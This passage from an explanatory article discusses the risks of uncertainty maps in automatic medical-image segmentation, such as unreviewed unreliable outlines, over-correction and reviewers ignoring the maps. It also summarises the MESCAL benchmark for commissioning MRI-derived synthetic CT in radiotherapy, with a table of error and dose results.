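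The same problem arises when software decides which scans a person checks. Duan and colleagues propose that scans with average uncertainty below their threshold could go straight to automatic measurement and surgical planning. By their figures, about one in ten of those scans would have an unreliable outline, which they define as a Dice score below 0.80.

Reviewers may also change a correct outline because the map marks it as uncertain. In the prostate study, an oncologist extended a rectum outline to include a highly uncertain region that they had left out in the first round. This may be an example, but there was no reference to show which version was right. None of these reader studies counted how often a warning led a reviewer to make a correct outline worse.

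A third risk is that reviewers ignore the maps. The clinicians in the rectal cancer study largely ignored them, and the two in the Delft study doubted the uncertainty values. Maps that highlight every boundary could explain these reactions, but neither study tested this.

### Checks before clinical use

Before a hospital treats patients with new software, its physicists commission it by testing it on cases with known answers and comparing the results with set tolerances. *Standardizing MRI-only radiotherapy commissioning* (Cusumano, Maspero and colleagues, April 2026) presents a benchmark for synthetic CT made from MRI and used with photon beams. The benchmark comes from the MESCAL project, which collected scans of 16 brain and 16 pelvic patients from two centres and processed them with four commercial products.

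The researchers compared each synthetic CT with the patient's real CT. They measured the intensity error and recalculated the treatment dose. They also aligned both CTs with a cone-beam CT to check whether the synthetic CT would lead staff to position the patient in the same place.

| Check | Pelvis | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error inside the body | 30–70 HU | 40–130 HU |
| Difference in dose to targets and organs | Within 3% | Within 4% |
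| Positioning within 1 mm and 1° of the real CT's result | 74% | 89% |
| Plans that met the dose criteria | 37 of 43 | 30 of 39 |

A plan met the dose criteria if the dose to targets and organs differed by less than 2% and 95% of points matched within 2% and 2 mm. Cusumano and colleagues derived their tolerances from the plans that passed, so a hospital can compare its own results with those of synthetic CTs that gave an acceptable dose.

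The commissioning checks don't include an uncertainty map. They also require a real CT, so they can show that a synthetic-CT product works on a sample of patients but can't detect an error in a later patient who has only an MRI. A map could in principle help with that patient, but the hospital would first have to commission it by measuring how many known errors it flags on local scans that have a real CT. The MESCAL tolerances don't cover commissioning a map.
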